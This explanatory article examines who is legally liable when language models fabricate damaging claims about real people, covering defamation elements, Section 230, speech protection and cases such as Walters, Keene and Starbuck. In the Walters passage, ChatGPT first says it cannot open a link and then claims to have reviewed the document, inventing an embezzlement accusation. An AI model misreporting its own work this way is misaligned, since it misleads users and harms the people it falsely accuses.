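# Who bears legal liability when a language model invents facts about real people

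## How models invent facts about people, and who can be held responsible

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce false and damaging statements about real people, such as accounts of crimes they did not commit or lawsuits nobody filed. A fabrication, which engineers usually call a hallucination, is a false statement that a model produces without support in its sources. When a fabrication does harm, the loss may fall on the company that trained the model, the business that put the output before the public, the person who asked the question and passed the answer on, or the person the answer described. Courts have only begun to decide who should bear it, mostly by applying law made for newspapers, websites and physical goods.

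In one of the best documented cases, from Norway, Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" in August 2024, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. ChatGPT said that two boys aged 7 and 10 had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that Holmen was serving 21 years for murdering them and trying to murder his third son. The full answer appears in a complaint by noyb (2025), a Vienna non-profit that brings data-protection cases and represents Holmen. None of this happened, and nobody has ever accused Holmen, a private person, of a crime. But he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap between the two dead boys in the story was close to a real one in his family.

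Holmen told the BBC he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it. He complained to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and got a template reply. The data-protection complaint that followed was still pending in November 2026, according to noyb's case page. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions* pointed out that it is still unclear how the story came about. Holmen had run other searches that day, including one on his brother's name that produced several different stories, all wrong, and noyb conceded to the BBC that these searches could have influenced the answer about his children. The case is therefore good evidence that a model can produce such a story about an ordinary person, but much weaker evidence of how often a stranger who typed the same question would have got it.

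Four roles recur in these disputes. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the business that presents the model's output to others in its own product or service. The user is the person who types the prompt and may repeat the answer, and the subject is the real person or company that the output describes. In Holmen's case, two parties filled all four roles, since OpenAI both trained the model and ran the chatbot, and Holmen asked about himself. Often, different parties fill these roles. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) recounts how the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* printed an AI-generated summer reading list in May 2025. Only five of the fifteen titles existed, and the rest were invented books attributed to real authors. The newspapers were deployers, the authors were subjects, and the model's developer was not involved in the printing.

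### Likely text and looked-up text

A language model assigns a probability to each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that might come next in a text. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. On its own, the model does not look anything up, for example in a register of Norwegian convictions. Its sentences are true when the likely wording also happens to be accurate. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, points out that factual accuracy is not the direct goal of the process.

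A model's account of a head of state is usually accurate, because the training text covers such people thoroughly. The training text may contain almost nothing about a man in Trondheim with an ordinary job, but the model still produces a fluent biography of him. Earlier research cited in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found more fabrication about people and things that have no Wikipedia page. This is awkward for the law, because the people least covered in the training text also have no public record to set against the falsehood.

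The software also picks words with some randomness, so the same question can produce an accurate answer once and a false one the next time. A subject who wants to prove what the output was should save it. noyb's complaint includes a permanent link to Holmen's conversation.

When a model is connected to a search tool, the software runs a search and adds the retrieved text to the prompt before the model writes its answer. OpenAI made this change to ChatGPT after Holmen's question, and the murder story stopped appearing, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). Search generally reduces errors considerably, but many remain.

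Fan and colleagues put 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and computer code to a range of models, had a second model ask follow-up questions, and required sources for factual claims. For everything except the code, an automated judge then opened the cited sources and checked whether they existed and whether they supported the claims. The best setup, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, failed on about 30% of claims, compared with about 60% without search. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, and newer models have come out since. They report 95.1% accuracy for an OpenAI model with search on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short questions with a single settled answer.

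Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, fall nearer the easy end. The startup Oumi tested them for *The New York Times*, in an article that the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Across 4,326 SimpleQA searches, the answers were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. Google objected that the benchmark contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. The article also put the number of wrong answers at tens of millions an hour. Google handles roughly 570 million searches an hour, so a 9% error rate would mean about 50 million wrong answers, but only if every search produced an Overview and was as hard as the test questions. Neither study measured accusations against named people, so neither gives a rate at which models defame anyone.

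Models can still make errors when they use search, because the search may return a page that is wrong, incomplete or about somebody else, or the model may mishandle a good page. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested how well models detect and correct fabrications. It found that search results helped, but the benefit depended on the quality of the retrieved evidence and on the model's ability to filter and use it. One of Google's Overviews mishandled a good page when it said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It linked to the Hall of Fame's website, which lists him as an inductee.

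### Four kinds of error

The false statements that reach lawyers mostly fall into four kinds:

- Outright invention: ChatGPT output accused the law professor Jonathan Turley of sexually harassing students, and cited a *Washington Post* article that does not exist.
- Merging two people with similar names: Microsoft's Bing ran together Jeffery Battle, an aerospace lecturer, and Jeffrey Leon Battle, who went to prison after trying to join the Taliban.
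- Overstating the contents of a real document: a newspaper reports that police questioned a man, and the model's summary has them charging him (a hypothetical example).
- Attributing a claim to a source that does not contain it: a Google AI Overview listed four web pages in support of a statement that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the solar company Wolf River Electric, and by the company's account none of the four supports it.

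In the Battle case, nearly every detail was true of one of the two men. The summary began with the lecturer's degrees and Air Force service, then falsely attributed the other man's prison term to him in a sentence beginning "However, Battle was sentenced". Wolf River's case mixes two kinds of error, because the attorney general had sued several solar companies, but Wolf River was not one of them.

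Misattribution often gets too little scrutiny because a row of links looks like proof that somebody checked the answer. Oumi found that in October, the linked pages did not fully support 37% of correct AI Overviews. By February that share had risen to 56%, so the answers had become harder to verify even though they were more accurate.

Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge, uses slightly different categories and adds libel by omission, where each statement is true but a missing fact changes the meaning. His example is an account of the manslaughter case against the actor Alec Baldwin that leaves out that the case was dismissed. Libel by omission closely resembles overstatement, and any check that tests sentences one at a time would miss it.

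### What a subject has to prove

A subject who wants a remedy brings a civil claim, a suit by one private party (the plaintiff) against another (the defendant). The defendant does not risk prison. The plaintiff can ask for damages (money) or an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. An injunction against a newspaper can name the offending article, but it is less obvious what an injunction over a model's output should name, because the false sentence may not exist until somebody asks the question.

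The usual claim is defamation, the civil wrong of communicating a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. In the United States the plaintiff generally has to show:

- a false statement of fact (truth is a complete defense);
- that the statement is about the plaintiff and tends to damage the plaintiff's reputation;
- publication, which means communication to at least one person other than the subject, without a legal privilege such as the one that covers testimony in court;
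- fault, which for a private person means at least negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and for a public figure means actual malice: the defendant knew that the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was;
- harm, which courts may presume for some grave accusations, such as an accusation of crime.

Holmen's story would easily satisfy the first two items but would have trouble with the third, because Holmen himself is the only person known to have received the answer from ChatGPT. Noyb relied instead on European data-protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. Wolf River has a much stronger case on publication and harm. Its complaint lists customers who backed out after reading about the supposed lawsuit, and four of the contracts that Browning describes add up to about $363,000.

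### How far a case has got

Most of the confusion about early AI rulings comes from mixing up the stages of a civil suit. The plaintiff files a complaint. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the suit before anyone gathers evidence. The judge decides that motion as if the plaintiff's factual allegations were true. If the suit survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a decision without trial on the ground that no material fact is in real dispute. Any remaining claims go to trial, and the loser can appeal.

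The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023 after ChatGPT, summarizing a real lawsuit for the editor of a gun-news site, falsely said Walters was accused in it of embezzlement. The court denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss in January 2024 but granted it summary judgment in May 2025. The two rulings are consistent because they came at different stages. On the motion to dismiss, the court had only to decide whether Walters might win if everything in his complaint were true. By summary judgment it had evidence, including the editor's acknowledgment that the output was not factual and Walters's admission that he had suffered no damages.

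So when a headline says a judge has "allowed" a suit against an AI company, the judge has not found that the output was defamatory or that the company was at fault. But the ruling gives the plaintiff access to the company's internal records and makes a settlement more attractive. A defendant's win at summary judgment also needs careful reading, because it may rest on facts specific to the case. Walters lost partly because the only person who read the output about him did not believe it, whereas Wolf River alleges that its customers believed what they read about the company.

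Trial-court rulings also do not bind other courts, and Browning wrote in January 2026 that no case able to settle the law had yet gone through the appeals courts. Some suits never produce a ruling on the main question. Battle's, for example, went to private arbitration in October 2024 because of a clause in his Microsoft account agreement.

### Who might pay

| Who acted | What that party could have prevented | Law that may reach it |
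|---|---|---|
| Developer | The fabrication itself, through training, testing and blocks on outputs after a complaint | Defamation; product liability; data-protection law in Europe |
| Deployer | The display of the output to others, through review, limits on the product and prompt correction | Defamation; consumer-protection law; its contract with the developer |
| User | The spread of the statement, by checking before repeating it | Defamation; for lawyers and parties in court, penalties from the judge |
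| Subject | Very little, beyond telling the company that the output is false | None; the subject keeps the loss if no claim succeeds |

More than one row can apply to the same falsehood, and the party that pays may not be the one whose system invented it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses *Mata v. Avianca* as a standard example. In that case, a US federal court fined two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers were the users and could have looked the cases up.

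By default, the party in the last row bears the harm. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had exposed a foreign-bribery scandal, but ChatGPT described him as one of the people jailed for it. His lawyers sent OpenAI the formal notice that precedes a defamation suit in Australia, but he later dropped the matter. By then, a newer version of ChatGPT described him correctly. Hood also cited the expense of suing a technology giant and the difficulty of showing how many people had seen the false version.

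## Whether the company is the author of the output or only its carrier

When a subject sues an AI company in the United States, the company may invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. This defense doesn't depend on whether the output was true or the company was careful. If Section 230 covers a model's output, the company can end the suit early, and the subject has to find someone else to sue.

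The distinction between author and carrier could matter a great deal in *Keene v. Google*, a pending federal case in Illinois. James Keene, a former FBI informant whose memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's AI Overviews said in May and June 2025 that he was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. He complained three times, and Google allegedly apologized each time, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). Those complaints would be useful evidence of fault against an ordinary publisher, but they probably wouldn't matter if Section 230 applied, because courts since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) have generally let a service keep its immunity even after someone tells it that a user's post is false.

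### How the statute draws the line

*Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?* (2024) quotes the core provision of Section 230, under which no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider." An interactive computer service is, roughly, any service or software that gives many people access to a server, so Google Search and ChatGPT both plausibly qualify. A defamation claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker almost by definition.

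The immunity covers only information provided by "another" information content provider, a term that includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company can therefore be both a service and a content provider, and it has no immunity for material it helped to create, even if somebody else did most of the work.

Read literally, "in part" would leave very little of the immunity, since every website formats and ranks what its users post. Courts have narrowed the phrase with the material-contribution test, under which a service loses immunity when it helps make the content unlawful, but not for ordinary handling of that content. The federal appeals court for the western states set out the test in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The defendant's site required people looking for a roommate to state their sex, their sexual orientation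 and whether they had children, then matched them on the answers. The court refused immunity for those questions because the site had contributed materially to the alleged housing discrimination, but it allowed immunity for an open comment box where users could write what they liked.

A defamatory sentence is unlawful because of the false accusation in it, so the test's result for a language model depends mostly on where that accusation came from.

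### One accusation in three versions

Suppose a local blog falsely reports that a dentist was convicted of insurance fraud, and a search engine shows a link to the blog with the false sentence copied word for word. The dentist can sue the blog's publisher but not the search engine, which has strong immunity in this case.

Now suppose a chatbot reads the same post and writes that, according to a local blog, the dentist has a fraud conviction. Immunity for this faithful paraphrase is contested. Under the material-contribution test, the company can reasonably argue that although its system chose the words, the accusation is still the blog's, and rewording it did not make it defamatory. But the reader gets a new sentence from the company instead of an excerpt from somebody else's page. *Beyond the Search Bar* (Gray and Block, 2024) describes chatbots as something like search engines that also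 synthesize what they find, which blurs the older distinction between linking to content and creating it.

Small departures from the source matter a great deal in this middle case. If the blog said "accused" and the chatbot wrote "convicted," the chatbot added the damaging part. Courts will probably face such facts soon. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who counts American suits over AI defamation, noted in Reason's *Large Libel Models* that the eighth and ninth suits alleged mischaracterization rather than outright invention.

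Finally, suppose that no blog, court record or other document ever accused the dentist, and the chatbot made up the conviction. The company's claim to immunity is then weak, because it can't point to another provider as the source. It might answer that its model only "remixes" what other people wrote. Krista Baughman, a lawyer for the activist Robby Starbuck in a suit against Google, argued in the Daily Journal that this defense should fail where a plaintiff can prove that the false information never existed in any form before. Baughman has an obvious interest in the point, but her argument is hard to answer, because no one else made the accusation, even if other people supplied the vocabulary and sentence patterns.

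The murder accusation against Keene seems to merge two people, which is closer to invention than to paraphrase. The Overviews cited a Wikipedia page that, by Keene's account, did not contain the statements. They may have given Keene the life sentence of Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer he informed on. If so, the accusation had no source, even though each fact in it came from somewhere. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes Keene's amended complaint, which also objects to a September 2026 Overview that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin." Keene did plead guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997. If some article had already called him a kingpin, Google would have a better claim to immunity for that phrase than for the murders.

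### The arguments for and against immunity

The law firm Crowell & Moring makes the case for immunity by citing earlier rulings on neutral tools. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), for example, an appeals court held that a website's group recommendations and notifications were content-neutral and therefore protected. By extension, a model would also be neutral because it draws on text that other people wrote and applies the same procedure to every prompt, regardless of whether the result flatters or defames someone. The analogy is flawed because the website in *Dyroff* steered users toward posts that other users had written, whereas a model composes new text, even if its procedure is neutral.

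Section 230's definition of a service includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content," and a summary is a digest in the ordinary sense of the word. But that definition determines who can claim the immunity, not who created a given piece of information. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI chatbots, as GZERO Media reported, because generating new material goes beyond picking or digesting what already exists. His remark is not binding, and the Supreme Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

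Another argument for immunity is that the user sometimes supplies the unlawful part, as when someone types a false accusation and asks a model to turn it into a press release. The law professor Jess Miers told Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when it has reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately gets around them. Eric Goldman, another law professor, has suggested that the law might come to treat the model and the user as co-creators. Under the present wording, that would not make the company immune, since a co-creator is responsible "in part." Miers expects that generative AI will eventually need a new immunity, which is some evidence that the existing one fits badly. The argument based on the user's role does not apply to searches like "Jimmy Keene net worth," where the user supplied only a name and an innocent question.

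Former Representative Chris Cox, who helped write Section 230, said in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates unlawful content, "Section 230 will not be a defense," as quoted in Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Courts give little weight to what a legislator says decades after a vote, but his reasoning follows the statute's text, under which a service that helped create content cannot claim that somebody else provided it. Volokh and fellow law professor Jane Bambauer reach the same conclusion in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). According to Semafor, a German court applying different law similarly held that Overviews are Google's own content.

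The opponents have a much stronger argument when the model invents an accusation. A court could reasonably decide either way on a faithful paraphrase.

If a chatbot's developer is the author of its answers, a travel website run by another company that displays those answers can argue that they are information from "another" provider and that the website is only the carrier. Section 230 also protects users, so a person who reposts an answer online could try the same argument. A deployer that writes the chatbot's instructions or edits its answers would have a harder time. Section 230 does not cover print, so the newspapers that printed the invented summer reading list could not have used it for their paper editions.

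### What defendants and courts have done

The closest ruling so far concerns advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that scammers had fed a message into Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generated further text and images for the ads. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal trial court in northern California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that the scammers had inspired the wording, "but that language is still the creation of Meta."

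On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over the same kind of fraud. Those plaintiffs had alleged only that Meta's algorithms spread ads that the scammers wrote, and Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claim. The two decisions are useful to compare because they had the same judge and defendant and differed mainly in who allegedly wrote the words.

*Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests one reading of *Bouck*, on which any new wording from a model falls outside the statute. That would leave even a faithful paraphrase unprotected. On a narrower reading, the statute doesn't apply because Meta's tool allegedly added false claims of its own, which fits the material-contribution test better. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) says that platforms may lose protection for the output of their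 AI tools if other courts follow.

*Bouck* is also a fragile precedent. The March ruling came on a motion to dismiss, and in June Seeborg dismissed the case on another ground. The plaintiffs had overcome Section 230 with the theory that Meta helped to write the false statements. Seeborg held that if it had, and the statements led people to buy shares, then the suit was really a securities case, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. Another judge followed him in two related cases in July. A defamation plaintiff would not face that bar, but an appeal in *Bouck* may never reach the immunity question.

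Defendants in the defamation suits have relied mainly on arguments other than Section 230. OpenAI argued in its motion to dismiss *Walters*, among other things, that the editor could not have understood the statement as defamatory and that ChatGPT's output was not a publication, according to Haynes Boone. Google made similar arguments when Starbuck sued it in Delaware over false accusations that included sexual assault. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the July ruling that let the suit proceed, lists Google's three arguments as damages, publication and actual malice, with no mention of Section 230 among them. Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory.

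It is unconfirmed whether Google raised Section 230 in *Keene*. Bot Mutiny's summary of Google's earlier arguments lists a disclaimer about mistakes and a claim that Overviews are only starting points for research, but does not mention immunity. The judge let the main claims proceed in September 2026, and Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

The chatbot company Character.AI also did not claim the immunity in a suit over harm to a user. One observer told Fortune (2025) that this was a kind of recognition that the defense is probably not valid for chatbots. That may be right, but companies have other reasons not to claim it. A company might have to show the plaintiff its search logs or training data to prove that an accusation came from a third party, and a clear loss would help every later plaintiff. A defendant can also usually raise the defense after an early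 motion fails, so Google has not necessarily given it up in Delaware.

No American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answer in a defamation suit. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *Defamation in the AI Era*, calls the question unsettled. Lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson (2026) see courts becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 immunity in AI cases, at least on a motion to dismiss. Reluctance at that stage alone would hurt defendants considerably, because much of the immunity's value is that it can end a suit early.

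### Bills to change the statute

Congress could settle the matter by amending Section 230. Senator Josh Hawley's 2023 No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would have excluded generative AI from the protection, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced a bill in December 2025 that would repeal the whole section two years after enactment. It will also lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

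Excluding AI from the immunity would matter most for paraphrases, since the immunity is already weak for invented accusations. Full repeal would also expose companies to liability for ordinary search snippets and users' posts, so a search engine might start removing a page whenever somebody complained about it.

### Whether the output is protected speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech, including through civil damages, and Congress cannot remove that limit by amending Section 230. Whether a model's output counts as speech is a separate question from who provided it. Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it should generally be protected. On their account, a model has no rights, but the people who build it have a right to speak, and its users have rights to speak and to receive information. Peter Salib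 replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody communicates anything when a model generates a sentence, because no person chose or intended that message. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a wrongful-death suit against Character.AI said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

Whether model output counts as speech matters in practice because it affects whether a company can be held liable without fault. The First Amendment limits libel suits, chiefly by requiring fault, though newspapers have its full protection and still lose such suits. If model output were not speech at all, a state could in principle make a company pay for every false accusation, however careful the company had been.

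The two defenses also conflict. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and therefore not someone else's information under Section 230. If an AI company claims a newspaper's constitutional protection for its chatbot's sentences, a court could apply the same reasoning and deny it Section 230 immunity. The company could also end up with neither defense, a risk that Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* points out for platforms.

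## Whether a chatbot's answer is a published statement that readers would believe

A company that can't claim immunity may still win because nobody except the subject read the output, or because no sensible reader would have taken it as fact. Google has made both arguments in its pending cases, and OpenAI won *Walters* partly on the second argument.

### When one reader is enough

Publication requires much less in defamation law than in ordinary speech. If a secretary opens and reads a letter that accuses the boss of theft, the writer has published the accusation. By the same logic, a chatbot's answer can count as published if one person other than its subject sees it, even if it never appeared on a public page and nobody at the company read it. OpenAI disputed this early in *Walters*, but the judge refused to dismiss the suit. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment*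 (2024), OpenAI argued about meaning, fault and damages instead.

An answer seen only by the person it describes has not been published. This rule is awkward for plaintiffs in AI cases because the obvious way to discover a fabrication is to type in one's own name. A screenshot proves that the model can produce the accusation, but not that anyone else received it. Asking a friend to run the same search may not help much either, since courts generally treat plaintiffs as having consented to a publication they arranged.

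People who sue newspapers rarely have trouble proving that somebody read the article, because courts presume so if the newspaper circulated. Judge Adams noted this rule in letting Robby Starbuck's Delaware suit against Google proceed. But a chatbot's answers are not public and, unlike a newspaper article, can differ for each reader. Google's AI Overviews are somewhat closer to a newspaper because anybody who looks up a name may see one, although their wording also changes.

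The best proof is a reader who comes forward. According to Bot Mutiny, Keene's amended complaint names people who he says saw the same or similar Overviews. Starbuck, who is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI products generated between August and October 2025, alleges that two strangers approached him. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other seemed to believe he had taken part in the January 6 riot at the Capitol. He has not named either stranger. Google argued that he had to say who received each statement and in what circumstances, but Adams held that a general description of the recipients was enough at this stage. Starbuck's lawyer conceded at the hearing that someone would eventually have to identify and question the two strangers.

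Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI reported giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe this number from an AI he described as a habitual source of falsehoods. Adams accepted the number anyway because it was possible. The AI probably made it up, since a chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of other people's conversations. But the number helped Starbuck reach the stage where he can ask Google for the real records.

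Those records, if the company has kept them, could settle the matter. If they show only the questions, a plaintiff could try sampling the answers. Suppose a subject's lawyers ask the chatbot a neutral question about the subject 200 times, and the false accusation appears in 10 answers, or 5%. If 40 other people asked much the same question, the chance that none of them received the accusation is 0.95 to the 40th power, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one did is about 87%. That would be fairly good evidence, since a plaintiff generally has to show only that publication was more likely than not. But the estimate would be unreliable if the company had changed the model since, or if the 40 people had worded their questions differently. It is also unclear how courts would treat such evidence.

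### The exchange behind *Walters v. OpenAI*

Frederick Riehl, the gun-news editor who received the false statement in *Walters*, was unusually well placed to recognize it as false. He had been friends with Mark Walters for more than a decade and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group for which Walters was a spokesman. On May 3, 2023, the foundation sued Washington State's attorney general over his office's investigation of it. Riehl had a press release about the suit and a link to the complaint. OpenAI's lawyers reconstructed what happened next from chat logs and depositions (testimony under oath before trial), so their account is detailed but partisan.

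Riehl began by pasting parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately. He then started a new conversation and supplied only the link. The version he was using had no internet connection, and the exchange went like this:

1. Riehl asked ChatGPT to read the linked document and list the accusations against the defendant. The answer was that it could not access the internet or retrieve documents, and that he should consult a lawyer.
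2. He entered the link again with no other text. This time ChatGPT produced an apology, a statement that it had reviewed the document, and a summary of a suit about embezzlement by the foundation's unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer.
3. He asked "can you read this" and gave the link once more. The answer was yes, and the embezzler now had a name, Mark Walters.
4. He asked for the paragraph about Walters. ChatGPT supplied one, which described Walters as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer. Walters had never held either post.

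Apart from Riehl's requests, all the model had to work from was a web address that contained the foundation's initials and the word "Complaint."

Riehl testified that he knew right away that something was wrong. He searched the web for embezzlement accusations against Walters and found none, and the case number in ChatGPT's answer belonged to an unrelated case. He also phoned the head of the foundation, Alan Gottlieb, who told him that the story was completely made up. All this took about an hour and a half, according to the ABA Journal, and Riehl never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters each retyped the original prompts word for word, and neither could reproduce the error. Walters sued a month later without first asking OpenAI for a correction.

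Riehl had also seen many warnings. OpenAI's terms of use advised users to check the output, and a line under the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." He acknowledged that ChatGPT had given him "flat-out fictional" answers before.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on meaning, fault and damages. On meaning, she held that a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" could not have concluded that the output communicated "actual facts," according to extracts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog. She relied on the warnings, Riehl's experience with the product, and the fact that the model's training data ended before the foundation filed its suit. She also held that the output had no defamatory meaning as a matter of law because Riehl himself did not believe it. Courts in other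 states may not follow that second holding. Delaware, for example, does not require that any recipient believed the statement, as Adams held in *Starbuck*.

On fault, Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make things up. Cason rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, however much care it took. She also classed Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made extensive efforts to reduce fabrications, and Walters offered no expert to rebut him. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no damages.

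The finding that Riehl did not believe the output is open to some doubt. In a footnote, OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged his testimony that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters, in files that were not public, but they argued that no reasonable user would have read the output that way. Yet Riehl searched the web for embezzlement charges against Walters, his friend, and then phoned the head of the organization Walters had supposedly stolen from, so he was treating the charge as at least possible. Cason's wording allows for this. She wrote that a reasonable user would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it," and people often verify an alarming claim because they think it could be true. Riehl clearly disbelieved the story after 90 minutes, but it is harder to say whether he disbelieved all of it in the first ten.

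### Whether a warning changes the meaning

Every major chatbot now carries some warning about mistakes, so the effect of *Walters* on later suits depends largely on how much the warnings contributed to the result. Lawyers at Loeb & Loeb, in *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025), attributed the result to both the warnings and Riehl's admission that he did not believe the output. According to the post on Eric Goldman's blog, if warnings alone are enough to defeat liability, suits of this kind will fail.

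Eugene Volokh argued against that result before Walters sued, in *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk of Error*, a post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. He pointed out that a person who repeats a damaging rumor is liable for it even if they call it a rumor and so warn listeners that it may be false. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, people are liable for repeating a libel even if they expressly say they don't believe it. Volokh reasoned that if stating disbelief is no defense, then neither is a notice that an answer may be inaccurate.

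In another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh accepted that labeling a text as fiction or parody may well be effective, because the label tells readers that the text makes no factual claim. But AI companies don't describe their chatbots as fiction generators, which would be a poor business model. They advertise general reliability and admit to occasional error. Volokh also quoted OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which warned that fabrications can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models.

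The reply is that readers judge a statement in its context, and they have less reason to believe a chatbot than a newspaper or even a gossip. Someone who passes on a rumor implies that somebody had a reason to start it, whereas a user who understands chatbots knows that an answer may have no basis at all. Volokh's co-blogger Orin Kerr suggested in the technology's early days that nobody who tried ChatGPT could think its output was factually accurate. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute defends the *Walters* ruling on narrower grounds, emphasizing that ChatGPT had told Riehl it couldn't open the link and had no information about the period when the foundation sued.

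OpenAI's lawyers cited several precedents on context, but most don't apply well to a general warning. In *Herring Networks v. Maddow* (2021), an appeals court held that no reasonable viewer would take a television host's remark that a rival network "really literally is paid Russian propaganda" as objective fact. That case was about one speaker's obvious exaggeration. In *Pace v. Baker-White* (2020), the publication used hedges such as "we believe," which showed readers how confident its authors were. The closest precedent is *Eros v. Mangrove* (2021), where a New York appeals court gave weight to a disclaimer about the accuracy of everything in a report.

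A chatbot shows the same standard warning under correct and invented answers, so the warning can't help a reader tell them apart. It also doesn't make any given answer very doubtful. In Oumi's test of AI Overviews, 91% of the answers were right by February 2026. A reader who knew that figure and read in an AI Overview that a contractor had a fraud conviction might reasonably think the statement was probably true, and would hire someone else. Volokh therefore has the better argument about general warnings. *Walters* is easier to defend as a case about specific red flags, since Riehl had the real complaint, an accurate summary from the same chatbot, and an answer stating that the chatbot could not open the link.

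So far, judges in the later cases have not let companies win early because of a warning. Google argued in *Keene* in January 2026 that, because of its disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe Overviews conveyed facts, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2026). In September, Judge Thomas Durkin found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. In *Starbuck*, Adams declined to consider the text of Google's warnings because nothing yet showed which users had seen them. Google can raise the argument again in both cases once there is evidence about what people saw.

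### Summaries that overstate a real document

In June 2026, Volokh described the eighth and ninth suits on his list in *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*. Sergii Grybniak, who had sold crypto tokens to the public, sued Google and X over AI summaries of a real case against him. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, had accused him of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A federal court found against him on registration but held that the fraud allegations needed a trial. He then settled without admitting or denying the allegations, paid a $100,000 penalty and accepted restrictions on his future conduct.

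According to Grybniak, the AI products turned this into a court finding of fraud. One output stated that he had committed securities fraud according to the SEC and "a federal court ruling." The part about the SEC seemed true to Volokh, but the part about the court seemed wrong.

People often sue newspapers over this sort of error, and courts have established rules for judging it. A judge can compare the summary with the court record. A summary with mistakes is not libelous if its gist is true, which roughly means that an accurate version would have left readers with the same impression. Publishers also have a privilege to report on official proceedings, but only if the report is fair and accurate.

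Google and X can argue that the gist was true. The SEC accused Grybniak of fraud, and the final judgment barred him from violating two provisions on misleading investors. Grybniak answers that those provisions require only negligence and that no court found fraud. He seems to have the stronger argument about the phrase "committed securities fraud," since most readers would treat a judge's finding as much more serious than an agency's accusation. The other disputed output, that he was "legally held responsible" for misrepresentations, is closer to what the judgment contains.

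A general warning about mistakes would also help the defendants here less than it helped OpenAI. Riehl checked quickly and found no sign of an embezzlement case, but someone who checked the claims about Grybniak would find a real case and an SEC press release describing a "fraudulent securities offering," and might well conclude that the summary was right.

### Proving a loss

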